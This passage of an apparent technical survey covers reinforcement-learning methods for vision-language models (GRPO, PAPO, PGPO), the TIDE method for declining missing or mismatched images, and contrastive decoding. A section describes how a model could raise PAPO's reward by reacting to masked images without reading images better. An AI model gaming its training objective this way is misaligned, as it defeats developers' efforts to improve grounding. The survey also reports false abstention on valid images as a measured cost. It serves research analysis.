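Suppose the question is "What colour is the dog's collar?" and four attempts answer "blue", "blue", "red" and "green", where blue is correct. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the right attempts get +1 and the wrong ones −1. One of the right attempts describes the blue band round the dog's neck, while the other guesses blue because dog collars are often blue. Every token in both gets +1, so training reinforces the guess as much as the answer based on the image.

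The same happens with several images. *ASTERISM* (2026) points out that the training update does not distinguish an answer read off one image from an answer that combines several. A model could learn to answer questions comparing two X-rays by looking only at the later one.

The quantity that GRPO maximises, averaged over tokens and attempts, is

$$J_{\text{GRPO}} = \min\big(\rho_t A,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon_l,\,1+\epsilon_h)\,A\big) - \beta\,\text{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}})$$

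Here $\rho_t$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the attempt. The clip limits how much one update can change a token's probability, and the last term keeps the model near its starting point, as in preference training. A popular variant called DAPO drops the last term and skips questions on which all attempts are right or all are wrong, since the attempts then have zero advantage.

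### Gains without images

In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models this way without any visual information, then tested them with images. The 3-billion-parameter model still improved about half as much as it did when trained with real images, and the 7-billion-parameter model nearly four fifths as much. Some of this improvement may reflect useful skills, such as more careful arithmetic, but it can't come from better reading of images. The researchers also found that long training with real images can weaken grounding while benchmark scores stay high.

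In *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) examined the errors that remain after such training. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO and sorted 200 of its errors by hand. In 67% of them, the model had misread the image, for example by attaching the label *x* to the wrong side of a triangle, though its algebra was often correct.

### Longer reasoning and visual errors

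*More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were built on. On five benchmarks of questions about what an image shows, the reasoning models did worse overall at both sizes tested, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Scores fell less for models trained only with reinforcement learning than for models that had first learned to copy written-out reasoning.

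The reasoning models also gave less attention to the visual tokens and more to the words of the instruction, and the shift grew as the reasoning got longer. (Attention weights set how much each token draws on the others.) The shift fits the idea that the models rely more on the language prior, but as with long captions, it isn't proof, because later words can draw on image information that earlier words already contain.

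Liu and colleagues then changed the length of the reasoning directly by capping the number of tokens, adding the word "Wait" to make a model continue, or shifting its internal values in a direction that separates long reasoning from short. Accuracy usually rose with length and then fell. It tended to peak at shorter lengths on questions about what an image shows than on mathematical ones. Keeping the reasoning format but removing its content lowered accuracy on both kinds of question, so switching off the reasoning is not a safe fix for these models.

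To summarise the tradeoff, they built RH-Bench, with 500 reasoning questions and 500 perception questions, and ran each model at several reasoning lengths. Each length gives a pair of accuracies, *R* for reasoning and *H* for perception. After rescaling both to run from 0 to 1 and sorting the pairs by *R*, they take the area under the curve:

$$\text{RH-AUC} = \sum_i \frac{(R_{i+1} - R_i)(H_{i+1} + H_i)}{2}$$

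Suppose three lengths give *R* values of 0, 0.5 and 1. If the matching *H* values are 1, 0.8 and 0, the area is 0.65. If perception declines sooner, with values of 1, 0.2 and 0, the area is 0.35.

The table shows some of the results, with accuracies measured at each model's normal length. "Copying first" means supervised training on written-out reasoning before reinforcement learning.

| Model | Training | Perception accuracy | Reasoning accuracy | RH-AUC |
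|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ocean-R1-3B | Reinforcement only | 52.8% | 45.6% | 0.53 |
| R1-OneVision-7B | Copying first | 55.7% | 44.2% | 0.46 |
| OpenVLThinker-7B | Copying first | 59.2% | 48.9% | 0.54 |
| ThinkLite-VL-7B | Reinforcement only | 63.3% | 50.4% | 0.52 |
| MM-R1-7B | Reinforcement only | 60.3% | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| Ocean-R1-7B | Reinforcement only | 62.3% | 51.8% | 0.63 |

RH-AUC can mislead a buyer who relies on it alone. ThinkLite-VL-7B is more accurate than Ocean-R1-3B on both kinds of question, by 10.5 and 4.8 points, but its RH-AUC is slightly lower. The rescaling probably explains this. If it is based on each model's own range, a fall in perception accuracy from 63% to 62% counts as much as a fall from 63% to 40%.

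The evidence against training models to copy first is also weak, because only two of the 7B models were trained that way and all the models learned from different data. Every model in the study comes from the Qwen2.5-VL family.

### Why step-by-step prompting helped in a medical study

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) seem to have found the opposite in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*. They tested 11 models on seven tasks, and asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of the comparisons.

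None of the seven tasks used an image. Three required the model to judge a suggested answer to a medical question, notice that none of the options was right, or recognise a nonsense question. The other four tested recall of publications, such as giving an article's title from its number in PubMed, a database of medical papers. Kim and colleagues define a medical hallucination as any misleading medical content, so their count covers errors of knowledge and logic.

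The two findings therefore concern different errors. Working through a question may help a model notice that two drugs interact, but it cannot add detail to the visual tokens of an X-ray. The comparisons also differ, because the medical study gave the same model two prompts, while *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* mostly compares models with different training.

The content of the reasoning steps may matter more than their number. Kim and colleagues describe an earlier method for radiology reports, chain-of-medical-thought, whose steps follow a radiologist's routine. The model first names the organs in the image, then locates abnormalities, and finally gives a diagnosis. They report that it cut the most serious hallucinations by 38% compared with ordinary report generation. The first two steps concern the image, whereas the prompt in their own experiments, "Let's think step by step", doesn't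 specify what the steps should cover.

### PAPO: comparing the full image with a masked one

Perception-aware policy optimisation (PAPO), the method that Wang and colleagues propose, keeps the answer-only reward and adds a term that favours attempts whose wording depends on the image. After the model has written an attempt, the program blacks out a random 60% of the image's patches and computes how probable the same tokens would have been. The new objective is

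$$J_{\text{PAPO}} = J_{\text{GRPO}} + \gamma\,\text{KL}\big(p_\theta(a \mid x,q)\,\|\,p_\theta(a \mid x_{\text{mask}},q)\big) - \eta_1 H - \eta_2 H_{\text{mask}}$$

Here *x* is the full image and $x_{\text{mask}}$ is the masked one. The KL term grows as the probabilities with the two images diverge, and γ sets its weight. *H* and $H_{\text{mask}}$ are the entropies with the full and masked images. The program estimates the KL term as *r* − log *r* − 1, where *r* is the ratio between the two probabilities.

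Suppose the model gives "blue" a probability of 0.6 with the full photograph and 0.15 with the masked one. Then *r* is 4 and the term is 1.61. In the attempt that guessed from habit, the probability of "blue" might drop only from 0.6 to 0.5, which makes the term 0.02. Both attempts get the same reward for being right, but the one that used the photograph gets more overall.

Wang and colleagues trained several models on about 39,000 questions and averaged their accuracy over nine test sets, mostly covering mathematics, logic and counting. The last two rows show results for ordinary methods that the team adjusted to make the comparison fairer.

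| Model | Ordinary method | Accuracy | With PAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | GRPO | 47.9% | 49.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GRPO | 58.8% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | GRPO | 46.8% | 49.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | DAPO | 52.4% | 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | DAPO | 55.0% | 63.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GRPO without its KL penalty | 61.3% | 61.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | DAPO with an entropy penalty | 62.3% | 63.2% |

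The paper's headline gain of 4.4% to 17.5% is relative to the baseline's accuracy. The 17.5% figure comes from the 7B model with DAPO, whose training had collapsed in the later stages. When an entropy penalty delays that collapse, PAPO's lead shrinks from 8.2 points to 0.9. PAPO's advantage over GRPO at 7B nearly disappears when GRPO also runs without its KL penalty. At 3B, PAPO still leads by 3.0 points in the same comparison.

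The gains are also uneven. With GRPO at 7B, accuracy on a test of counting objects in artificial scenes rose from 73.9% to 89.8%, which accounts for about three fifths of the average improvement. PAPO should help with counting because it depends heavily on the image, but accuracy on the other tests changed little, which is not apparent from the average.

When the researchers sorted errors by hand again, they found 30.5% fewer misreadings of the image. They also followed 60 questions that the GRPO model had got wrong by misreading the image. The PAPO model answered 41% of these correctly, still misread the image on 24%, and made another kind of error on 25%.

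The method is sensitive to its settings. Using a completely black image instead of a partly masked one raised the 3B model's average only to 48.5%. Masking the patches that looked most important worked less well than masking at random. Raising γ from 0.02 to 0.04 made training collapse, and accuracy fell to 34.4%. The second pass through the model also lengthened each training step by 19% for the 3B model and 42% for the 7B model.

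### PGPO: more credit for words that depend on the image

PAPO still spreads the answer's reward evenly over the tokens. Perception-Grounded Policy Optimization (PGPO), which Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Not All Tokens See Equally*, moves that reward towards the tokens that depend most on the image. For each position in an attempt, it compares the model's probabilities for the next token with and without the image:

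$$S_t = \text{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, q, w_{<t})\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid q, w_{<t})\big)$$

where $w_{<t}$ stands for the tokens already written. Most tokens have a very low *S*. Numbers and geometric terms score higher, and in image captions correct words score higher on average than hallucinated ones.

The program takes log(1 + *S*) to tame extreme values, then rescales the results within each attempt to give a score *I* from 0 to 1. The score sets a weight:

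$$\omega = \begin{cases} I/\tau & \text{if } I < \tau \\[4pt] 1 + b\,\dfrac{I-\tau}{1-\tau} & \text{if } I \ge \tau \end{cases} \qquad \tau = 0.4,\quad b = 2$$

Finally, it rescales the weights so that they add up to the number of tokens, and multiplies each token's advantage by its weight. Here is an invented example for a correct attempt with an advantage of +1:

| Token | *S* | Score *I* | Weight | Final advantage |
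|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| collar | 0.22 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| is | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| dark | 1.01 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 1.82 |
| blue | 1.72 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.73 |

GRPO would have given each of the five tokens an advantage of 1. PGPO gives most of the credit to "dark" and "blue", which the model could not easily have guessed.

In a wrong attempt, the signs reverse and "blue" gets −2.73. This helps if the collar was red. But if the model identified the collar's color correctly and then made an arithmetic mistake, training will penalize most heavily the part it got right.

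The PGPO paper reports an average improvement of 18.7%, but this is a gain in percentage points over models with no reinforcement learning at all. Against other methods trained on the same data, the gain is much smaller:

| | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 27.3% | 36.0% |
| GRPO | 43.8% | 50.9% |
| DAPO | 43.8% | 52.7% |
| PAPO | 45.2% | 53.6% |
| VPPO (trains only on image-dependent tokens) | 45.3% | 54.1% |
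| PGPO | 46.0% | 54.7% |

PGPO beats DAPO by about two points and VPPO, the closest competing method, by less than one. DAPO's 7B training collapsed, so Ye, Li and colleagues used the best version saved before the collapse. PAPO beats that version by 0.9 points, the same margin as in the fairer comparison in PAPO's own paper, so 0.9 points is probably a realistic estimate of PAPO's benefit at 7B.

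Reducing the credit for low-scoring tokens helped more than increasing it for high-scoring ones. On MathVerse, a set of mathematics questions with diagrams, the 3B model scored 58.8% with DAPO, 60.3% with the reduction alone, 59.0% with the increase alone and 62.1% with full PGPO. Leaving out the final rescaling gave 60.2%. Raising the threshold τ from 0.4 to 0.6 lowered the score to 56.1%, below DAPO. MathVerse is also one of the benchmarks in the main results, so a developer with other data will probably need to tune the settings again and may gain less.

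Training with PGPO took about 10% longer than with DAPO. Giving DAPO the same extra time raised its average by only 0.1 points, so the longer run doesn't explain PGPO's gain.

Both methods were developed on models of at most 7 billion parameters and tested mainly on questions with one short answer. Their effect on a long X-ray report, which has no single answer to match, is unknown.

### Satisfying the objective without seeing better

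PAPO's extra term measures whether the model's probabilities change when part of the image is masked, but it doesn't measure whether the model's words are true. The same weights produce both sets of probabilities, so the model can widen the gap by doing worse with the masked image. If the probability of "blue" stays at 0.6 with the full photograph but falls from 0.15 to 0.01 with the masked one, *r* rises from 4 to 60, although the model reads the collar no better. It might do this by learning to write differently whenever it detects black patches.

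Wang and colleagues observed a cruder version of this in a 7B model whose training had collapsed. Its reasoning filled up with unrelated words and numbers, and its KL values varied 8.4 times as much from token to token as the GRPO model's. The entropy terms in the objective are meant to prevent this by penalizing erratic text, but they do not check that the model has read the image correctly.

PGPO has a different loophole. It rescales the scores within each attempt, so some token gets the top score even if the whole attempt barely depends on the image. The total credit also stays fixed, so a correct guess gets as much as a correct reading of the image, just as it does under GRPO.

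Changing one fact in the image is a better test for these problems than more masking, which cannot expose them because a model trained against masks may have learned to react to the masks. For example, a developer could recolour the collars in 100 dog photographs, pair each original with its edited version, and count the pairs in which the model names both colours correctly. If PAPO's extra term triples during training but the count only rises from 60 to 61, the model has mostly learned to react to masks. A rise to 75 would mean that it identifies collar colours better. Training a second copy without images then shows how much of any benchmark gain came from training with them.

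The same idea can improve the training questions. Ye, Jiang and colleagues built artificial scenes in which the question stays fixed and never names the object to find, so the model has to locate it in the image. With ordinary GRPO and no extra visual term, a 7B model's accuracy at finding the object rose from 42.5% to 87.5% on scenes more crowded than any in its training. This suggests that rewarding only the answer can teach a model to use the image when it can't guess the answer from the text, although photographs and X-rays are much harder to vary in such a controlled way.

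## Training a model to decline when the image is missing or wrong

Preference training and reinforcement learning normally use questions with the right image attached. Developers have to add questions with a missing or wrong image so that the model learns to decline when an upload fails or images get mixed up.

### Questions that an image cannot answer

Researchers first encountered this problem with real users. In *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (2018), Gurari, Li and colleagues published more than 31,000 questions from blind people, who each took a picture with a phone and asked about it aloud. Many of the pictures were of poor quality, and the people who answered could mark a question as unanswerable. *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* (2021) reports that 28% of the questions were unanswerable.

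VizWiz is a realistic test because its failures occurred naturally. Its weakness as training data is that each question comes with only one picture, so a model can learn which wordings tend to go unanswered instead of checking the picture.

Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, tested whether models withhold an answer in three situations: the right option is missing from a multiple-choice list, the whole list is unsuited to the question, or the image does not match the question. They built the test on MMBench, a general multiple-choice benchmark, according to *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024). Most of the models tested, including GPT-4V, struggled to varying degrees. The third situation is a mirage test, but a mismatched image is only one way an input can fail.

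### Why ordinary training allows mirages

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) traces mirages to two gaps in ordinary supervised training and proposes a method, TIDE (Training with Informative-Divergence Evidence), to close them.

The first gap is that ignoring the image may cost a model very little. Suppose every training question is "What colour is the collar?", and 90 of 100 dogs wear blue and 10 wear red. A model that reads every photograph correctly gives the right answer a probability of 1, so its loss is 0. A model that ignores the photographs does best by always giving "blue" 0.9 and "red" 0.1. Its average loss is

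$$-(0.9 \ln 0.9 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.33$$

If half the collars were blue, the loss would be 0.69. If 99 of 100 were blue, it would be only 0.06. In general, the gap between the best model that uses the image and the best one that ignores it is

$$H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V) = I(A; V \mid Q)$$

where *A* is the answer, *Q* the question, *V* the image and *H* the entropy. The right-hand side, the conditional mutual information, is the information that the image adds once the question is known. When the question gives most of the answer away, training has little reason to prefer the model that looks.

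Using images still lowers the loss, so this does not prove that training produces a model that ignores them. Ahmed and colleagues hypothesize that the language model's long earlier training leads the combined model to rely on text over images.

The second gap affects even a model that reads every photograph perfectly. If the training set contains no black or mismatched pictures, the model's response to one has no effect on the loss. It could decline or answer "blue", and the loss would be 0 either way. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that the model fills the gap by averaging over the images that usually go with the question:

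$$p(\text{blue} \mid q, \text{no image}) = 0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.9$$

Greedy decoding would then answer "blue". The averaging is an assumption, but it would explain the finding by Asadi and colleagues that mirages of medical images lean towards disease, because people tend to collect and ask about images that show something noteworthy.

The paper's data loosely fit the first part of the argument. Ahmed and colleagues ran five models on ten collections of questions, with and without images. The images raised average accuracy by 77 points on DocVQA, a set of questions about scanned documents, but by only 3 points on MicroVQA, the microscope benchmark. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which they later trained, produced mirages on 19% of the invalid inputs from DocVQA and 85% of those from MicroVQA. However, MicroVQA's questions are multiple-choice and DocVQA's are nearly all open, and a list of options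 may itself encourage guessing.

### Contrasting the right image with wrong ones

TIDE has two stages. In theory, the first gives the model a reason to use the image, by comparing how strongly the right image and several wrong ones support the correct answer. For each image $v_k$, the theory defines a score and a loss:

$$s_k = \log \frac{p(a \mid q, v_k)}{p(a \mid q, \text{blank})}, \qquad L = -\log \frac{e^{s_0}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}} = -\log \frac{p(a \mid q, v_0)}{\sum_k p(a \mid q, v_k)}$$

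Here $v_0$ is the right image. Suppose there are five images and the correct answer is "blue". A model that ignores the images might assign "blue" a probability of 0.9 with each one, so the fraction is 0.9/4.5 = 0.2 and the loss is 1.61. If a model instead assigns "blue" 0.9 with the right image and 0.1 with each of the other four, the fraction is 0.9/1.3 and the loss is 0.37. Ahmed and colleagues prove that, as long as the image adds some information, no model that ignores it can minimise the sum of the ordinary loss and this one.

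The proof does not cover the paper's actual method. The first stage of training compares a vector for the question with a vector for each image, and rewards the model when the right image is the closest match. This stage changes only the connector and doesn't use the answers. It teaches the connector which images suit a question, but that doesn't guarantee that the answer will depend on the image.

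Training on the theorem's own contrast in an earlier experiment barely reduced mirages. On 64 questions from the training data, the share for which the right image scored highest rose from 75% to 94%, so the model had learned the task. But its mirage rate on separate test questions fell only from 75.9% to 71.8%. One reason is that the probability for the blank image cancels out of the formula, so training on the contrast doesn't teach the model what to do with a blank.

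### Training on four versions of each question

The second stage supplies the missing examples. Each training question appears four times with different images:

| Image shown with "What colour is the collar?" | Target |
|---|---|
| The right dog photograph | "Blue" |
| A black picture | Decline, because the image is blank |
| Another photograph of the same kind, such as a dog without a collar | Decline, because the image does not show what the question is about |
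| An image of another kind, such as an invoice | Decline, for the same reason |

The loss is the ordinary supervised loss averaged over the four versions. Since all four ask the same question, the model can't tell from the question's wording whether to decline.

Ahmed and colleagues made 12,000 examples from 3,000 questions, which came from ten collections covering chest X-rays, microscope slides, documents, photographs with text in them and video frames. In this stage, they trained only low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to the language model.

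### Results on 15 trained models

The test had 1,000 other questions, again in four versions each, so 3,000 of the 4,000 inputs were invalid. Ahmed and colleagues trained ten models in the same way. They repeated the training for three of these models with different random seeds, which set the random choices in training, and this produced 15 trained versions.

The mirage rate on invalid inputs fell in every case, from between 45.0% and 88.2% before training to between 2.9% and 18.1% after. The table shows some of the results:

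| Model | Mirages before | Mirages after | Valid images declined after | Accuracy on valid images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, mean of four runs | 45.0% | 9.4% | 14.8% | 47.0% → 49.1% |
| Idefics3-8B | 88.2% | 16.0% | 6.9% | 45.4% → 41.0% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 70.6% | 12.2% | 3.9% | 48.7% → 52.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B, first run | 60.3% | 13.4% | 5.2% | 49.8% → 52.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B, second run | 60.3% | 5.4% | 22.3% | 49.8% → 45.3% |
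| InternVL3-8B, first run | 70.7% | 13.5% | 6.2% | 52.9% → 49.6% |
| InternVL3-8B, second run | 70.7% | 2.9% | 44.3% | 52.9% → 35.9% |

The lowest mirage rate, 2.9%, belongs to a model that also declined 44.3% of the valid images.

GPT-5.5 judged each answer using the question and a short caption of the image that the model had been shown. It counted an answer to an invalid input as a mirage unless the answer acknowledged the problem or described what the wrong image showed. An answer that described the absent subject as if it were present always counted as a mirage.

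To check the judge, two people labelled 420 answers without knowing which version of the model had written them, and a third settled their disagreements. With the sample weighted to match the full set, the judge's agreement with the human labels had a kappa of 0.63. The judge flagged 96% of the mirages that people found, but only 60% of the answers it flagged were mirages according to the human labels, so the real mirage rates are probably lower than the reported ones. The improvement held under the human labels. For one run of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the estimated rate fell from 39.4% to 11.8%, compared with 44.8% to 13.9% under the judge.

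Two other checks support the result. Ahmed and colleagues had already used 712 of the test questions, or material related to them, during development. On the 288 new questions, rates fell from 39.6–86.3% to 2.0–12.0%. They also tested one run of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, without further training, on questions from MMStar, a general benchmark. Mirages fell from 38.0% to 5.2%, accuracy stayed about the same (56.3% before, 56.7% after), and the model declined to answer for only 2.7% of the valid images. They had first removed questions that a replacement image might happen to answer, which probably made the wrong images easier to spot.

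Training also made the model less sensitive to prompts. When the instructions required a direct answer, the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate rose from 44.7% to 89.9%, while the trained model's rose only from 13.9% to 15.6%.

### Which examples mattered

Ahmed and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with different sets of examples, using the second stage alone. The first three columns of figures give the mirage rate for each kind of invalid image, on 500 development questions:

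| Training examples | Black | Same kind | Another kind | Valid images declined | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% | 49.0% |
| Valid images only | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0% | 56.2% |
| Valid and black | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0% | 59.0% |
| Valid and both kinds of wrong image | 21.8% | 15.0% | 1.6% | 26.4% | 47.2% |
| All four versions | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% | 51.8% |
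| Valid, black and random wrong images | 0% | 16.2% | 1.2% | 24.0% | 48.4% |
| Valid images, some with unanswerable questions | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% | 56.8% |
| LRV-Instruction | 82.2% | 73.2% | 66.4% | 1.4% | 54.0% |

The second row shows a risk for anyone who tunes a model on their own images. Ordinary training on correct answers raised accuracy by seven points, but it also made the model answer almost every invalid input. Part of the increase on wrong images may come from the training answers, which were typically a word or two long. The judge would have accepted a description of the wrong image, but answers that short have no room for one.

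Teaching the model to refuse was not enough either. For the row with unanswerable questions, the researchers kept the right image and asked questions that no picture can answer, such as who took it. The model learned to refuse these questions but still answered most questions about black and wrong images. Training on LRV-Instruction, which includes questions about absent objects, had the same weakness. Only training with invalid images taught the model to decline them, and randomly chosen wrong images worked about as well as carefully matched ones. On two other seeds, the random images did worse by less than two points.

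There is much less evidence for the first stage. Used alone, it raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate from 45.0% to 72.6%. In the earlier experiment, which left images of another kind out of training, the rate was 9.4% with both stages and 9.7% with the second alone. On MMStar, adding the first stage helped slightly, lowering the rate from 7.3% with the second alone to 5.2%. Running the stages in reverse order gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B an average rate of 55.0% over the four runs, higher than the original model's 45.0%. However, five of the 15 trained versions had lower mirage rates with the reverse order than with the normal one. A developer could reasonably start with the second stage alone, though Ahmed and colleagues did not test that on the other nine models.

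### Valid images declined

False abstention means declining when the image supports an answer. Its rate ranged from 3.5% to 25.0% across the four runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compared with 2.6% for the original model. The two runs with the lowest mirage rates (5.5% and 5.8%) had the highest false abstention rates, 23.8% and 25.0%. The other two had mirage rates of 12.1% and 14.4% and false abstention rates of no more than about 7%.

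These differences seem to reflect how readily each run declines more than how well it recognises a bad image. The researchers lowered the logit of the refusal's first token, which makes a model decline less often, much like moving a confidence threshold. On the development questions, this cut one run's false abstention from 29.2% to 10.0%, with a mirage rate of 10.3%. When two of the runs declined the same number of valid images, their mirage rates differed by at most 2.7 percentage points. A developer can therefore adjust the balance between false abstentions and mirages after training, but needs labelled examples to do so.

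The right balance depends on how often images are missing or wrong. Suppose a hospital sends 10,000 requests, of which ten have an invalid image, split evenly among the three kinds. At Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average rates, training would reduce the expected mirages from 4.5 to about one, but raise the number of valid requests declined from about 260 to 1,480. The most permissive run would decline about 350 valid requests.

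Some of those refusals replace answers that would have been wrong, so average accuracy did not fall. But accuracy does not reflect the full downside, because the training also gave the model correct answers to copy. In the table of training examples, the model trained only on valid images got 56.2% right, while the one trained on all four versions got 51.8%.

The model can decline far more valid images when the material is unfamiliar. When Ahmed and colleagues left one collection out of training at a time, the average mirage rate on the omitted collections was only 9.0%, but the model declined 59% of the valid images from PathVQA, a set of questions mainly about microscope slides, when that set was left out. Blurring valid images also made the model decline more of them, which may be the right response if the blur hides the answer.

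### Wrong images of the same kind

Most of the remaining mirages involve a wrong image that resembles the right one. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over the four runs:

| Image shown | Mirages before | Mirages after |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Another kind | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Same kind | 37.5% | 24.4% |

A hospital mix-up is more likely to attach another patient's chest X-ray than an invoice, so the last row matters most. A larger model did not solve this. For the 72-billion-parameter version, the rate on wrong images of the same kind fell only from 30.2% to about 26%. On ReXVQA, the chest X-ray benchmark, Qwen2.5-VL-7B still produced mirages on 27% of all invalid inputs after training. It rarely failed on black images or images of another kind, so it probably answered instead of declining for most of the wrong X-rays.

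Some of these errors may be impossible to avoid. If the question is "What colour is the collar?" and the wrong photograph shows a dog with a red collar, "red" is a correct reading of the picture, and nothing in the input shows that somebody meant another dog. Similarly, "Is there fluid beside the lung?" could be asked about any chest X-ray. Ahmed and colleagues looked for such cases in the training data and found only two clear ones among 3,000 questions. But they only counted cases where the answer matched and either the question was nearly identical or the image was the same, so they would miss a different X-ray that could also answer the question. The human labellers found these cases hard too. They disagreed on 46 of 140 answers about wrong images of the same kind, compared with 13 of 140 about black images.

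Pairs like these may also cause some of the false abstention. Suppose the training data contain equal numbers of right and wrong X-rays that the model can't tell apart, with "answer" as the target for the right ones and "decline" for the wrong ones. The loss is then lowest when the model gives answering and declining a probability of 0.5 each, and small random differences between runs could tip greedy decoding either way. This explanation fits the results of the earlier experiment, where collections with more mirages on wrong images of the same kind also tended to have more false abstention (rank correlation 0.82 for the second stage alone and 0.58 for both stages).

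### Checks outside the model

Software can catch a missing image before the model runs by checking that the request contains an image file, that the file opens and that the pixels are not all the same colour. These checks take a few lines of code, need no access to the model's weights and would rarely reject a valid image. They matter because, as Asadi and colleagues note, a model gives no sign that an upload has failed.

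Such a check would have removed much of the problem that TIDE solves. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, black images account for about 69% of the fall in mirages. Excluding black images, the mirage rate on wrong images fell from about 31% to 14%. The study used black images to represent missing ones, so its main test does not show what the trained models do when a request has no image.

A check for blank images cannot detect a wrong image. Ahmed and colleagues tried one such check, which compares the model's internal representation of the input with that of a black picture. It separated valid images from black ones perfectly, but did no better than chance at separating them from wrong ones.

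A separate model, SigLIP, can score how well an image matches a text, and a request can be blocked when the score is low. On the development questions, this gave the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B a mirage rate of 6.0% and false abstention of 25.8%, about the same as one TIDE run (6.0% and 29.2%). The TIDE model answered 45.4% of valid questions correctly, compared with 38.4% for the original model with SigLIP. At equal false abstention on the main test, TIDE had clearly fewer mirages in nine of 13 comparisons, and SigLIP had clearly fewer in one. But SigLIP works outside the model, so a hospital can use it even with a closed model that it rents. Adding an instruction to abstain gave worse results, with a mirage rate of 7.0% and false abstention of 38.0%.

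*Mirage Probes* (2026) looks for the failure inside the model, by testing whether its internal values predict a mirage. Nobody can observe directly whether an answer given with an image present was a mirage, so the method labels each answer by comparing it with the model's answer to the same question without the image. When Ahmed and colleagues used its code as a detector, 13.1% of invalid inputs still led to mirages, compared with 6.4% for TIDE's second stage. (A stricter judge, which saw only the text of each answer, produced both figures.)

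For images of the same kind, the most useful check may be to compare the patient and examination numbers stored with the file against those in the request. This would catch another patient's X-ray even when it looks like the right one. It would miss an X-ray filed under the wrong name, and it cannot work on a screenshot without numbers. It also does not verify that the right X-ray shows the relevant area. If the film cuts off the lower edge of the lung, where fluid usually collects, every number will match and the model may still report that the lung is clear.

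## Changing how a trained model chooses its words

Developers can also try to reduce hallucinations without retraining the model, by changing how it picks each token. They can adjust the logits, shift the model's attention towards the image, or edit its internal values.

The most widely used of these approaches, contrastive decoding, adjusts the logits. Much of its reported benefit comes from side effects that do not depend on what the image shows.

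### Visual contrastive decoding

Visual contrastive decoding (VCD), which Leng and colleagues introduced in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (2023), runs the model twice for every token. One run uses the real image and the other a distorted copy, usually the same picture under heavy random noise. The distorted copy should leave the model with little but its language prior, so a token that scores well in both runs probably owes its score to text patterns. VCD combines the two sets of logits:

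$$z_{\text{VCD}}(w) = (1+\alpha)\,z(w \mid x) - \alpha\,z(w \mid x')$$

Here *x* is the real image, *x′* the distorted copy and α the strength of the correction. Both runs also receive the question and the tokens written so far.

Suppose a model describing the dog photograph has written "The picture shows a". With α = 1 and invented logits:

| Token | Real image | Distorted image | VCD score |
|---|---|---|---|
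| "frisbee" | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2 × 2.2 − 2.0 = 2.4 |
| "dog" | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2 × 2.0 − 0.5 = 3.5 |

Ordinary greedy decoding would write "frisbee". The noise lowers the logit of "dog" a lot but barely lowers the logit of "frisbee", which suggests that "frisbee" came from text patterns. After the subtraction, "dog" has the highest score, so the model writes "dog".

Even in theory, VCD cannot correct every error. If the model mistakes a white stone for a ball, the error comes from the image. Noise hides the stone, so "ball" scores lower in the second run, and VCD makes the model more likely to choose "ball".

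Later methods keep the subtraction but weaken the second run in other ways. The table includes examples from *HTDC* (2026) and from *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods. Tong, Xia and Zhou (2025) proposed LayerCD in *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal LLMs with Layer Contrastive Decoding*.

| Method | What changes in the second run |
|---|---|
| Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) | The prompt gains a misleading instruction |
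| Self-introspective decoding (SID) | Only the least important visual tokens remain after the early layers |
| Language-contrastive decoding (LCD) | The language model works without the image |
| LayerCD | The image features come from the encoder's first layer, not its last |
| ConVis | An image generator draws a new picture from the model's own caption |

### Discarding improbable tokens

The subtraction can also promote nonsense. If "accordion" has a logit of −3 with the real image and −10 with the distorted one, its VCD score is 4, which beats "dog". To prevent this, VCD and its relatives apply a plausibility rule, which keeps a token only if

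$$p(w \mid x) \ge \beta \max_{v} p(v \mid x)$$

where β is usually 0.1. With the real image, "accordion" is less than 1% as probable as "frisbee", so the rule discards it. "Dog" is 82% as probable and stays.

The rule does not check whether a token matches the image, but it has a large effect on results when the model samples its answers.

### Higher accuracy from more "yes" answers

In *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, Yin, Si and Wang (2025) tested VCD on POPE, the benchmark of yes/no questions about objects, using LLaVA-1.5-7B with greedy decoding. The table gives results for two sets of questions, one on photographs from COCO and the other on photographs from GQA. The error counts follow from the other figures if each set has 3,000 questions, half with the answer "yes".

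| | Accuracy | "Yes" answers | Absent objects reported | Present objects missed |
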